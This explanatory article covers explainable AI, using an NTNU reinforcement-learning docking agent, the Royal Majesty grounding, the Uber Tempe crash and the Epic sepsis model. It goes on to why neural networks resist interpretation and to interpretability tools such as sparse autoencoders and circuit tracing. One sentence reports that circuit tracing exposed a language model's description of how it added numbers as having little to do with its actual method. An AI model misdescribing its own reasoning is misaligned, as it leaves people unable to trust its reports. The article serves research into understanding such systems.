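# Explainable AI: making black-box decisions understandable, with autonomous ships as the main example

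## Background: explainable AI and a ship that docks itself

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who build, supervise, approve or are affected by them. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software adjusts itself to fit data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of the resulting systems are black boxes, meaning that people can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system turns one into the other. In XAI, an explanation is information that answers a particular person's question about why a system made a decision.

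*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides from the US defence research agency DARPA, lists six questions that a user may have about a system. They include why it did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it fails, when the user can trust it and how to correct an error. Answering one of these seldom answers the rest. For example, a captain may know why a ship turned to port without knowing when its controller will fail.

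### From expert systems to learned models

Computer programs could explain their conclusions long before anyone spoke of XAI. In the early 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria likely to be causing a severe infection and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that it reasoned with if–then rules written by hand. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984), its explanations began as a debugging aid, a command Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in the programming language Lisp. The team then realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, and devised a way to translate it. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the result as "Why" and "How" explanations, which MYCIN drew from a trace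 of its reasoning.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1984), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected both experts and non-experts to accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that researchers on medical expert systems also came to believe that physicians would ignore advice given without a rationale.

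When the MYCIN group reused the rules in a tutoring program, GUIDON, they found that the rules explained surprisingly little to students. A successor, NEOMYCIN, so kept its problem-solving strategy separate from its medical knowledge, which meant it could also explain how it was approaching the diagnosis. In 1988, the researchers Swartout and Moore called the older idea, that recounting a program's steps explains its conclusion, the "recap as explanation myth". MYCIN's trace was an accurate record of its reasoning and still left many users unsatisfied, and a neural network does not provide even such a record.

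Expert systems went out of favour in the 1990s. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes this to the difficulty of building in expert knowledge, much of which is implicit. Learned models don't need hand-written rules, so a program that uses one has no such rules to show. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, count neural networks among the techniques that perform well but produce opaque models. Van Lent and colleagues first used the abbreviation XAI in 2004, but it caught on among researchers only after DARPA adopted it.

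DARPA launched its XAI programme in May 2017 and ran it for four years, with eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, the agency defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how it will behave in the future. The last requirement is demanding because the system must help users predict what it will do as well as understand what it has done. Some teams altered neural networks so that they would learn features people can recognise. Others trained models with a more readable structure from the start, or experimented on a finished black box to infer an approximate, readable copy. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists two areas of application: sorting events in multimedia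 data for intelligence analysts, and learning decision rules for autonomous systems. A ship that docks itself is an example of the second.

The programme also tested explanations in user studies with 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. Turek's slides do not include the data behind these conclusions, and users' preference for explanations is weak evidence that the explanations are good. With large language models, the problem has since extended to text, where XAI overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations.

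### How a neural network learns to act

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its inputs are called features; for a ship they might be the speed and the distance to the quay. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a further number called a bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. With one common choice of function, which replaces negative totals by zero, a unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ computes

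$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The results go to the next layer, and so on until the network produces its outputs. Layers between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep.

Training is the process of adjusting the weights and biases until the outputs serve their purpose. Often developers train a network on examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs with labels. Nobody has a table of the right thruster settings for every position in a harbour, so researchers on autonomous vessels often use reinforcement learning instead. *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), which presents a simulator for training unmanned vessels, describes it as learning by trial and error. The agent, here the controller together with its vessel, observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule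 that turns the state into an action is the policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training looks for the weights and biases $\theta$ that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The programmer writes the reward, but the behaviour is learned in training, so if the ship swings its stern out at a certain point, the reason can't be found in any line of code.

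By 2021, researchers had used the method to play Atari games from screen pixels, handle objects with a robotic hand and teach a robot to walk. Others had used it to make vessels follow a path, avoid collisions and dock.

### The docking agent

In 2020 Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained a docking agent for her master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, and researchers there later used it as a test case for explanation methods. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues describe the agent in detail in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2021).

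Docking takes a vessel from open water to the berthing point, a fixed place along the quay. The vessel approaches the harbour and manoeuvres into its berth, and then the crew moors it. The agent performs the approach and the berthing, starting from up to 400 m away. Both are hard to automate because the ship moves slowly and close to obstacles, and wind and other outside disturbances affect it more at low speed. Most traditional controllers also rely on a good mathematical model of the vessel and its surroundings. Such a model is difficult to obtain for docking, and reinforcement learning does not need one.

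The agent's network receives nine numbers at every step and returns five.

| | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}$ | Distance to the berthing point along the ship's own length and across it |
| | $\tilde{\psi}$ | Difference between the ship's heading and the heading it should have at the berth |
| | $u, v, r$ | Forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn |
| | $l$ | Contact flag: whether the ship has touched an obstacle |
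| | $d_{obs}, \tilde{\psi}_{obs}$ | Distance and direction to the nearest obstacle |
| Outputs | $f_1, f_2$ | Force of the two azimuth thrusters, −70 to 100 kN |
| | $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ | Angle of the two azimuth thrusters, −90 to 90 degrees |
| | $f_3$ | Force of the tunnel thruster, −50 to 50 kN |

Azimuth thrusters are propellers that can rotate to push in different directions; this ship has two at the stern. The tunnel thruster sits in the bow and pushes only sideways. The contact flag matters only in training, where a collision brings a large penalty and ends the attempt, so the other eight inputs carry the information in normal operation. The network has two hidden layers of 400 units each between its inputs and outputs. These sizes give the policy about 166,000 weights and biases, far fewer than a language model has but far too many for a person to follow by eye.

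The reward is the sum of four parts:

$$R = R_d + R_{\tilde{\psi}} + R_{obs} + R_{\dot{d}}.$$

The first part, $R_d$, grows as the ship nears the berthing point, up to 2.5 per step. The second, $R_{\tilde{\psi}}$, gives up to 2.5 more for the right heading, but only once the ship is close. $R_{obs}$ subtracts a little when the ship comes near an obstacle and 600 when it touches one. A single contact therefore cancels the maximum distance and heading rewards from 120 steps.

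Rørvik added the last part, $R_{\dot{d}}$, to correct a side effect of the obstacle penalty. The agent tended to stay away from the berth, because the berth lies against the quay and the quay counts as an obstacle. Rewarding the agent for reducing its distance to the berthing point offset this effect. The cause was easy to find because the developers had written the penalty themselves and could work out its effect without looking inside the network. Many decisions of a trained policy cannot be traced so easily to something the developers wrote.

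The agent learned in stages. It first learned to hold a position, then to berth from close by and to reach the area around the berth from outside the harbour. The results of these easier tasks were a starting point for learning the full task. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy after each batch of experience but penalises large changes from the previous version, because overreacting to one batch can leave the agent stuck with poor behaviour. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counted for a little over a third of the same reward now. The policy settled after about 6 million interactions, each made up of a state, an action and a reward. An attempt lasts at most 2,500 steps, so this took at least 2,400 attempts, and probably many more, because early attempts tend to be cut short by a collision.

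All of these attempts took place in a simple simulation of Trondheim harbour. The ship is a rigid body that can turn and move forwards and sideways. No external forces act on it, so the simulation leaves out the wind that makes docking hard in practice. The harbour is a polygon, and any contact with it counts as a failure, although real ships may touch the quay gently when they berth. Gjærum and colleagues note that the simulation ignores COLREG, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021) add in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* that training also ignored speed limits in the harbour. A later master's thesis, *COLREGs-aware automatic docking for autonomous surface vessels* (2023), addressed the collision rules.

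Nobody has shown this agent docking a real ship, although real vessels have docked automatically by other means. *Trajectory Planning and Control for Automatic Docking of ASVs with Full-Scale Experiments* (Bitar, Martinsen and colleagues, 2020), also from NTNU, describes docking a real autonomous surface vehicle with a program that plans a collision-free path and a conventional controller that follows it. It also mentions commercial demonstrations by Wärtsilä and Rolls-Royce, whose methods are not public. Learned policies have since been tested outside simulation on other tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (2025) reports field tests of a PPO-trained controller with six inputs and two thruster commands. The docking agent therefore provides good evidence about how explanation methods behave on a learned controller, but little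 about how such a controller, or its explanations, would perform in a working harbour.

### How explanation methods differ

Methods differ in how much of the model they explain. A local explanation accounts for a single decision. If the agent suddenly pushes the bow to port 40 m from the quay, a local explanation might trace this to an obstacle on the starboard side. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance how the agent trades speed against distance to the quay anywhere in the harbour. Gjærum and colleagues point out that a method can also explain a group of similar situations together, such as all approaches in which the ship starts out facing the wrong way. It is risky to apply a local explanation beyond similar situations, because an obstacle that determines the agent's decision at 40 m may have no effect on it at 300 m.

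Methods also differ in whether the explanation is part of the model or added later. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. For example, if a controller set the thrust to twice the distance to the berth minus five times the speed, anyone with those two numbers could work out the thrust and see which of them mattered more. The docking network is not interpretable, so it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. For this, the NTNU group mainly uses a linear model tree, a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch, which imitates the network and runs alongside it. Any post-hoc method can misrepresent the model, a risk that an interpretable controller avoids because its formula is the model.

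Explanation methods also differ in what they need access to. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It can change the ship's distance to the quay slightly and record how the five thruster commands respond, and in principle it would work just as well on a conventional controller. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation methods, are model-agnostic, and *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) applied both to a docking agent. A model-specific method uses the model's internal workings. Integrated gradients, for example, measures how steeply an output rises or falls with each input by calculating slopes through the network's layers, so it works only on models that have such slopes. Gjærum and colleagues define a model-specific method as one for a single specific model, which is too narrow to cover their own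 example; Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas come closer with "one type of model". In practice, access may determine which kind can be used. An inspector who receives the docking controller as a sealed unit, without its weights, can use only model-agnostic methods.

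## What is at stake when people cannot tell why a system acted

Opacity can do harm in three ways. A person supervising a system may fail to step in because they don't know that it has gone wrong. Its developers may fail to fix a fault because they can't see what causes the system's behaviour. A person injured by the system, or an investigator, may be unable to reconstruct or contest the decision. These people need different information at different times. An officer on a ship's bridge may have minutes to act, while a developer may have months to find a fault.

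The best-documented cases involve a ship with no machine learning on board, a test car whose worst faults were in rules that people had designed, and a hospital model that had learned from patient records. None involved a ship controlled by machine learning.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began within about an hour of departure, when the cable to the GPS antenna came loose.

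Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The autopilot kept following these estimates and no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest. The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total and with the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on a display in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant and took coordinates from this receiver every hour to plot on the chart, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

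The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but another manufacturer had made the autopilot and had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot also calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 m. But once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same speed and compass data and gave almost the same position, so the alarm stayed silent for the rest of the voyage.

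The officers needed to know only that the ship had been without a satellite position since early the previous afternoon. They could have acted on this at almost any time in the 33 hours after the ship lost the signal. Even the depth alarm might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding if someone had not left it at its harbour setting of zero. The NTSB concluded that a continuous GPS alarm would have alerted the crew shortly after departure. Such an alarm would very probably have helped, although the second officer did nothing when his lookouts reported unexpected red lights and later blue and white water dead ahead.

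Explaining the autopilot's steering, on the other hand, would have been useless. The autopilot was keeping the ship on its planned track according to the position it received, so an accurate explanation of any course correction would have been that the ship had strayed slightly from that track. The NTNU docking agent has the same weakness, because none of its nine inputs indicates whether the measured distance to the berth is accurate.

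### The Uber test car, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her in those seconds.

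| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
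| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. As a result, after most of the changes it treated a woman walking across the road as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and when a classification lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there usually would.

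By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. The software then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it worried about false alarms, and alerted the operator only when that second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. Software of this kind usually relies on learned models to classify objects, but discarding the history and delaying the braking were design choices.

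If the operator had taken 1.5 seconds to react, a full stop would have required a warning almost 3 seconds before impact. At 44 mph the car covered 20 m every second, so it would have travelled 30 m before the operator braked. It then needed about 22 m to stop, based on the average braking of 0.92 g that Tempe police measured on that road. Almost 3 seconds before impact, the software was still switching between "vehicle" and "other" and had not predicted a collision. The only useful message at that point would have been that it could not consistently classify what was ahead. Whether an operator could use such a message depends on how often the software also switched classifications for harmless objects, since frequent warnings would have brought back the problem of false alarms.

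The operator also needed to be watching the road, but she had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact, even without an explanation from the software.

Uber's developers had much more to gain from an explanation. A record of changing classifications and lost histories from earlier test drives could have shown them the flaw before the crash. Afterward, they changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Fortune (2019) quoted an earlier NTSB report as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report gives the more precise account a developer would need to find the fault: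 the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerted staff when the score was high. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed and validated it with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A person can follow this kind of calculation, but the model was opaque because it was proprietary, which worried outside researchers.

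Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model detected a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

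Part of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

A later study of 77,582 stays at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), pointed to a more serious problem. The model's AUC was 0.87 when every prediction up to discharge was counted. It fell to 0.62 when only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and to 0.47 when predictions made after clinicians first ordered a relevant test or treatment were also left out. The model therefore did no better than chance before the staff suspected sepsis. Less data is available that early in a stay,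 which may account for some of the fall. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model may also have performed poorly because it used antibiotics as an input. A doctor learns little from an alert triggered partly by their own order for antibiotics, because they already suspected an infection.

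Hospitals needed to know this before they switched the alerts on. A list of the weights, or a breakdown of a few high scores, could have shown a clinician that the model was drawing on the staff's own actions, but not how many cases it missed. Researchers discovered that by comparing scores with outcomes, without any explanation from the model. In this case, an explanation would have helped with finding the cause after testing had revealed a problem.

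Staff can also need explanations after a system is deployed. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The new disease may have made the scores unreliable, or more patients may have been dangerously ill. The number of alerts alone can't show which was true, but the inputs behind the scores might have.

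In a randomised study of 598 emergency patients at one facility, patients received antibiotics sooner when their clinicians could see the original model's alerts, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Epic released a second version in 2022. Across four US health systems, Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, which fell only slightly for predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis. Most of the new version's alerts are still false. It performs better than the original, but it is harder to read than the old formula because it combines many decision trees. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

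### Reconstructing and contesting a decision

Investigators could reconstruct both accidents because the machines had kept records. On the Royal Majesty, an automatic logger alternately recorded courses of 197° and 000° while the ship was steering about 336°, which let the NTSB date the loss of satellite data almost to the minute. For the Tempe crash, Uber gave investigators a playback of its sensor data. Such evidence depends on what a system records and whether its owner will share it.

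An injured person is less able than the NTSB to find out why a system acted. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, so a bereaved family may have to obtain the technical evidence again. A patient whose sepsis the Epic model missed would need the recorded scores, the inputs behind them and the proprietary model's weights.

Even a complete record would not fully explain why a learned ship controller acted as it did. An investigator with the docking agent's logged inputs and saved network could rerun the calculation and get the same thruster commands. This would establish what the controller did, but not which inputs mattered or why the network responded to them that way.

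### Human watchkeeping and the state of autonomous ships

Human operators are far from perfect. Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026) reports that the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), in its annual report of July 2025, saw no sign that significant collisions between merchant ships are becoming rarer. Recent examples include a fatal collision between the Verity and the Polesie, and the Solong's collision with the Stena Immaculate, which was at anchor. The MAIB also found that people are bad at monitoring, look for other things to do when they are not busy enough, and can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of danger. The Tempe operator and the Royal Majesty's officers both fit that description.

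Accident reports can't show how often a watchkeeper prevents an accident, though. Without the number of safe voyages, a list of collisions can't give an accident rate to compare with a machine's. Human lookouts also do work that nobody has written down. Marine Link describes lookouts stepping in when the officer of the watch is busy. Only a very sophisticated digital system could match this. On the Royal Majesty, it was the lookouts, with no instruments, who noticed that the surroundings were wrong.

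People's explanations are not always reliable either. The master of the Royal Majesty asked the second officer whether he had seen a certain buoy, and the officer said yes. He later testified that he had not seen it, but had checked the GPS and found the ship on track. Questioning him revealed the reason, which is an advantage people have over a neural network, but only after the ship had grounded. Investigators later learned that fishing boats had radioed a cruise ship in the area that evening, but they could not ask the officer whether he had heard the call because the company had released him and he had left the country.

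There is still little evidence directly comparing people with autonomous systems. Robosys, which sells navigation software, had people in a simulator try to tell the software's routes from those set by humans. Its chief strategy officer told Marine Link that the software's choices fell in the middle of the range, while some of the humans' choices were more extreme. This account comes from the seller, and it shows that the routes looked normal, not that they were safe.

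Autonomous ships are in limited service in 2026, and Marine Link describes autonomous operation as still in its infancy. One of its examples is a 26-metre crew transfer vessel for offshore wind farms, which Robosys fitted with its software in 2025. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, writes that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones, and the first international code for such ships, adopted in May 2026, is not mandatory. Kei, a vice president at the classification society ABS, which sets technical standards for ships, thinks the industry has paid too little attention to how people will supervise these systems and intervene in them. Aarset (2026), in *Book Review*, reports a similar view from researchers at NTNU and elsewhere, who want designers to start from the work operators actually have to do.

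As long as a person is in charge, on board or ashore, they need to learn of a problem early enough to act. If a ship is 40 m from the quay and approaching at 1 m/s, it will make contact in 40 seconds, and its supervisor has less time than that to act because the ship needs time to stop. An explanation that takes a minute to read would come too late for the supervisor and could only help investigators afterward.

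## Why neural networks resist interpretation

An investigator who has the docking agent's saved network has every number that determines what the agent does. Each of the 400 units in the first hidden layer has nine weights and a bias, which makes 4,000 numbers. Each of the 400 units in the second layer has 400 weights and a bias, which adds 160,400, and the five outputs add another 2,005. The total is 166,405 numbers, enough to fill 333 pages at 500 to a page, and an investigator could not learn why the agent turns to port by reading them.

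Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because of their size, but also because a single weight means nothing on its own. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights would not change the commands sent to the ship. Neither would swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections. Two lists of weights could therefore differ in almost every entry and still describe the same controller.

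### A different formula in each region

Each hidden unit outputs zero when its total is negative, so it is in effect either on or off. As long as the same units stay on, the network's computation up to its last step is a linear formula with a fixed slope for each input. The formula changes when a unit switches on or off.

A made-up controller with one input and two units shows what this means. It sets the thrust from the distance to the berth, $d$, in metres:

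$$\text{thrust} = \max(0,\; d-10) - \max(0,\; d-50).$$

When the ship is closer than 10 m, both units are off and the thrust is zero. Between 10 m and 50 m, only the first unit is on, and the thrust rises by one for each extra metre. Beyond 50 m, both units are on and the thrust stays at 40. So even with only two units, it takes three rules to describe how thrust depends on distance.

The docking network works the same way on a larger scale. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ record which units in each hidden layer are on (1) and off (0). The five totals that the network computes just before its last step are then

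$$z = W_3D_2\big(W_2D_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3 = Ax + c,$$

where $x$ holds the nine inputs, $A$ is a table of 45 slopes and $c$ is a list of five constants. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of decomposition to study trained controllers. An investigator could calculate the 50 numbers for any moment of a docking, and they would be exact. But they apply only until some unit switches, which may happen at the next step.

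The last step uses a function called the hyperbolic tangent to squeeze each total into the range −1 to 1. The function is steep in the middle, with a slope of 1 at a total of 0, and nearly flat at the ends. At a total of 3, the output is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.01. When a thruster is near its limit, a small change in any input therefore seems to have almost no effect on the thruster, even if that input pushed it to its limit.

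In principle, 800 units allow more than $10^{240}$ combinations of on and off, although a ship could only ever meet a tiny fraction of them. Cohan and colleagues measured how many regions a controller passes through. They used PPO, the algorithm that trained the docking agent, to train networks of 32 to 192 units to move simulated bodies that run, walk or swim. The number of region boundaries crossed during a movement was roughly proportional to the number of units. Along the finished controller's path, the number of boundaries rose by only about 50% during training.

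This surprised the researchers, since one might expect training to divide the situations a controller meets most often into ever finer regions. Paths made of random actions crossed boundaries about as densely. Cohan and colleagues conclude that training mainly fine-tunes the policy and adds little complexity along the path it follows. If the docking network is similar, its boundaries are not concentrated around the berth, and crossing one need not mean that the ship has begun a new manoeuvre. It may differ, because it has more than four times as many units as the largest network they tested, and most of their tasks involve repetitive movement. But they found a similar gradual increase on a simulated lunar landing, which is closer to docking.

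A controller can switch between linear formulas and still be readable. Control engineers often design controllers this way, for instance by using one set of constants at low speed and another at high speed, a method known as gain scheduling. The engineer chooses a few regions and knows the purpose of each. A trained network is harder to read because it has far more regions and no engineer chose them.

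### Training that rewards only results

A programmer who writes a conventional docking controller names its intermediate quantities, such as the stopping distance. A network trained by reinforcement learning has no such names. The docking agent's reward is calculated from the ship's position, heading and distance from obstacles, not from the values of the hidden units, and training keeps whatever settings of those units led to more reward. One unit might end up computing something close to a stopping distance, another a mixture of speed and heading that no sailor would recognise, and a third something useless that never reduced the agent's reward.

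Knowing the exact reward doesn't reveal which strategy the network learned. Gjærum and colleagues point out that docking has many possible solutions. In one of their examples, the network and the linear model tree that imitates it start from the same place and reach the berth by different routes.

The choice of inputs adds to the uncertainty. The network could, in principle, have calculated what it needed from the ship's position, heading and speeds. The developers also gave it more direct information, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, because this made training faster and more stable. The network therefore has more than one way to detect that the quay is close, and the list of inputs doesn't show which it uses. This overlap also causes problems for methods that calculate how much each input contributed.

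### Concepts that share units

A network would be much easier to read if each unit responded to one recognisable concept, such as a quay close by on the starboard side. Researchers have found units like this in image networks, including some that respond to curves, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated one possible reason with very small networks. A network can store more concepts than it has units if it represents each concept as a pattern across several units and lets the patterns overlap. They call this superposition. (They also call the concepts "features", although these are properties a network works out internally and not its raw inputs.)

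In the smallest case, two concepts share a single internal number. Suppose $a$ is the strength of "obstacle ahead" and $b$ the strength of "drifting sideways", each between 0 and 1. The network stores only the difference, $h = a - b$. The next layer recovers the first concept as $\max(0, h)$ and the second as $\max(0, -h)$.

| Obstacle ($a$) | Drift ($b$) | Stored number ($h$) | Recovered obstacle | Recovered drift |
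|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly as long as the obstacle and the drift do not occur together. When they do, the network recovers only a faint obstacle and no drift, an error that Elhage and colleagues call interference. Anyone inspecting the network has the same difficulty, because a stored value of 0.2 could mean either that both are present or that there is a faint obstacle and no drift.

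Storing several concepts in the same numbers is most useful when the concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together. Two independent concepts that are each present 5% of the time coincide at only one moment in 400, compared with one in four if each is present half the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five concepts in two numbers. When all five were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when the concepts were rare, it stored more of them. If five patterns lie evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a concept at full strength also registers at 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, and a small negative bias can filter out this interference.

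Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. In the docking network, distance, heading and speed matter at every step, so having them share units would bring little benefit. Rarer conditions, such as the stern being about to touch the quay, are better candidates for sharing. Gjærum and colleagues explained the network from its inputs and outputs, so their results do not show whether any of its 800 units serve more than one purpose.

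### Commands that only make sense together

The network's outputs can be misleading too. It gives each azimuth thruster a force $f$ and an angle $\alpha$, which together push the ship forwards with $f\cos\alpha$ and sideways with $f\sin\alpha$. If the force is zero, the angle has no effect, so explaining why the network output 40 degrees rather than 10 would not help explain the ship's motion.

The network's outputs could be even more confusing, because different commands can produce the same force. A force of 60 kN at 90 degrees is the same as a force of −60 kN at −90 degrees, and both are within the thrusters' limits. If the network switched from one to the other, a plot of its outputs would show the force and angle both changing sharply at once, while the simulated ship kept moving as before.

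The two stern thrusters can also partly cancel each other out. If both point straight ahead at 50 kN each, they push the ship forwards with 100 kN. If one turns 30 degrees to port and the other 30 degrees to starboard, each at about 58 kN, the forward push is the same. The sideways forces cancel, and so do the turning effects if the thrusters are mounted symmetrically. Small differences in several commands can instead add up to a large difference in total force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore compared the total forces and turning moment, as well as the separate commands, when they tested how well their tree imitated the network.

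Direct control of the thrusters gave the agent more freedom to find new strategies, but it made the purpose of the agent's actions harder to identify. A different design could have avoided this problem by having the network choose a total force and turning moment and leaving a conventional program to divide these among the thrusters.

### Reading language models from the inside

Most of the work on networks' internal calculations that has attracted attention since 2024 concerns language models. These models are much larger than the docking network, but they have the advantage for researchers that people can name the concepts in a text.

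Sparse autoencoders are a response to superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the internal activity of the first. It rewrites each list of activations $h$ as a combination of patterns $d_i$ from a much longer list, using only a few at a time. Training looks for patterns and strengths $s_i$ that make this quantity small:

$$\Big\|h - \sum_i s_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_i|.$$

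The first part penalises errors in reproducing the activity, and the second penalises the use of many patterns. In the example of the obstacle and the drift, a successful autoencoder would find two patterns, +1 and −1, but wouldn't name them. Researchers have to look at the inputs that activate each pattern most strongly and decide what they have in common, or have software write a description. Any activity that the combination of patterns fails to reproduce also stays unexplained.

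Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, connects such patterns into a diagram called an attribution graph. Researchers approximate the network as linear around a single prompt, much as the docking network is linear while no unit switches. This lets them calculate how much each active pattern contributed to later ones and to the answer. The method can also reveal false explanations, such as a language model's description of how it had added two numbers, which had little in common with the method it had used.

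An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe interference weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model more broadly. These are connections that appear between concepts because the concepts share units. Olah and colleagues say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid them. Superposition therefore makes it harder both to find the concepts and to work out how they affect one another.

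The most ambitious recent result comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers, at Anthropic, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word at some later point. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activity at layer $\ell$ would alter the activity at the final layer, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

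$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is a position in the text and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of words. "J-space" is the researchers' term for the part of the activity that a few such word patterns can account for.

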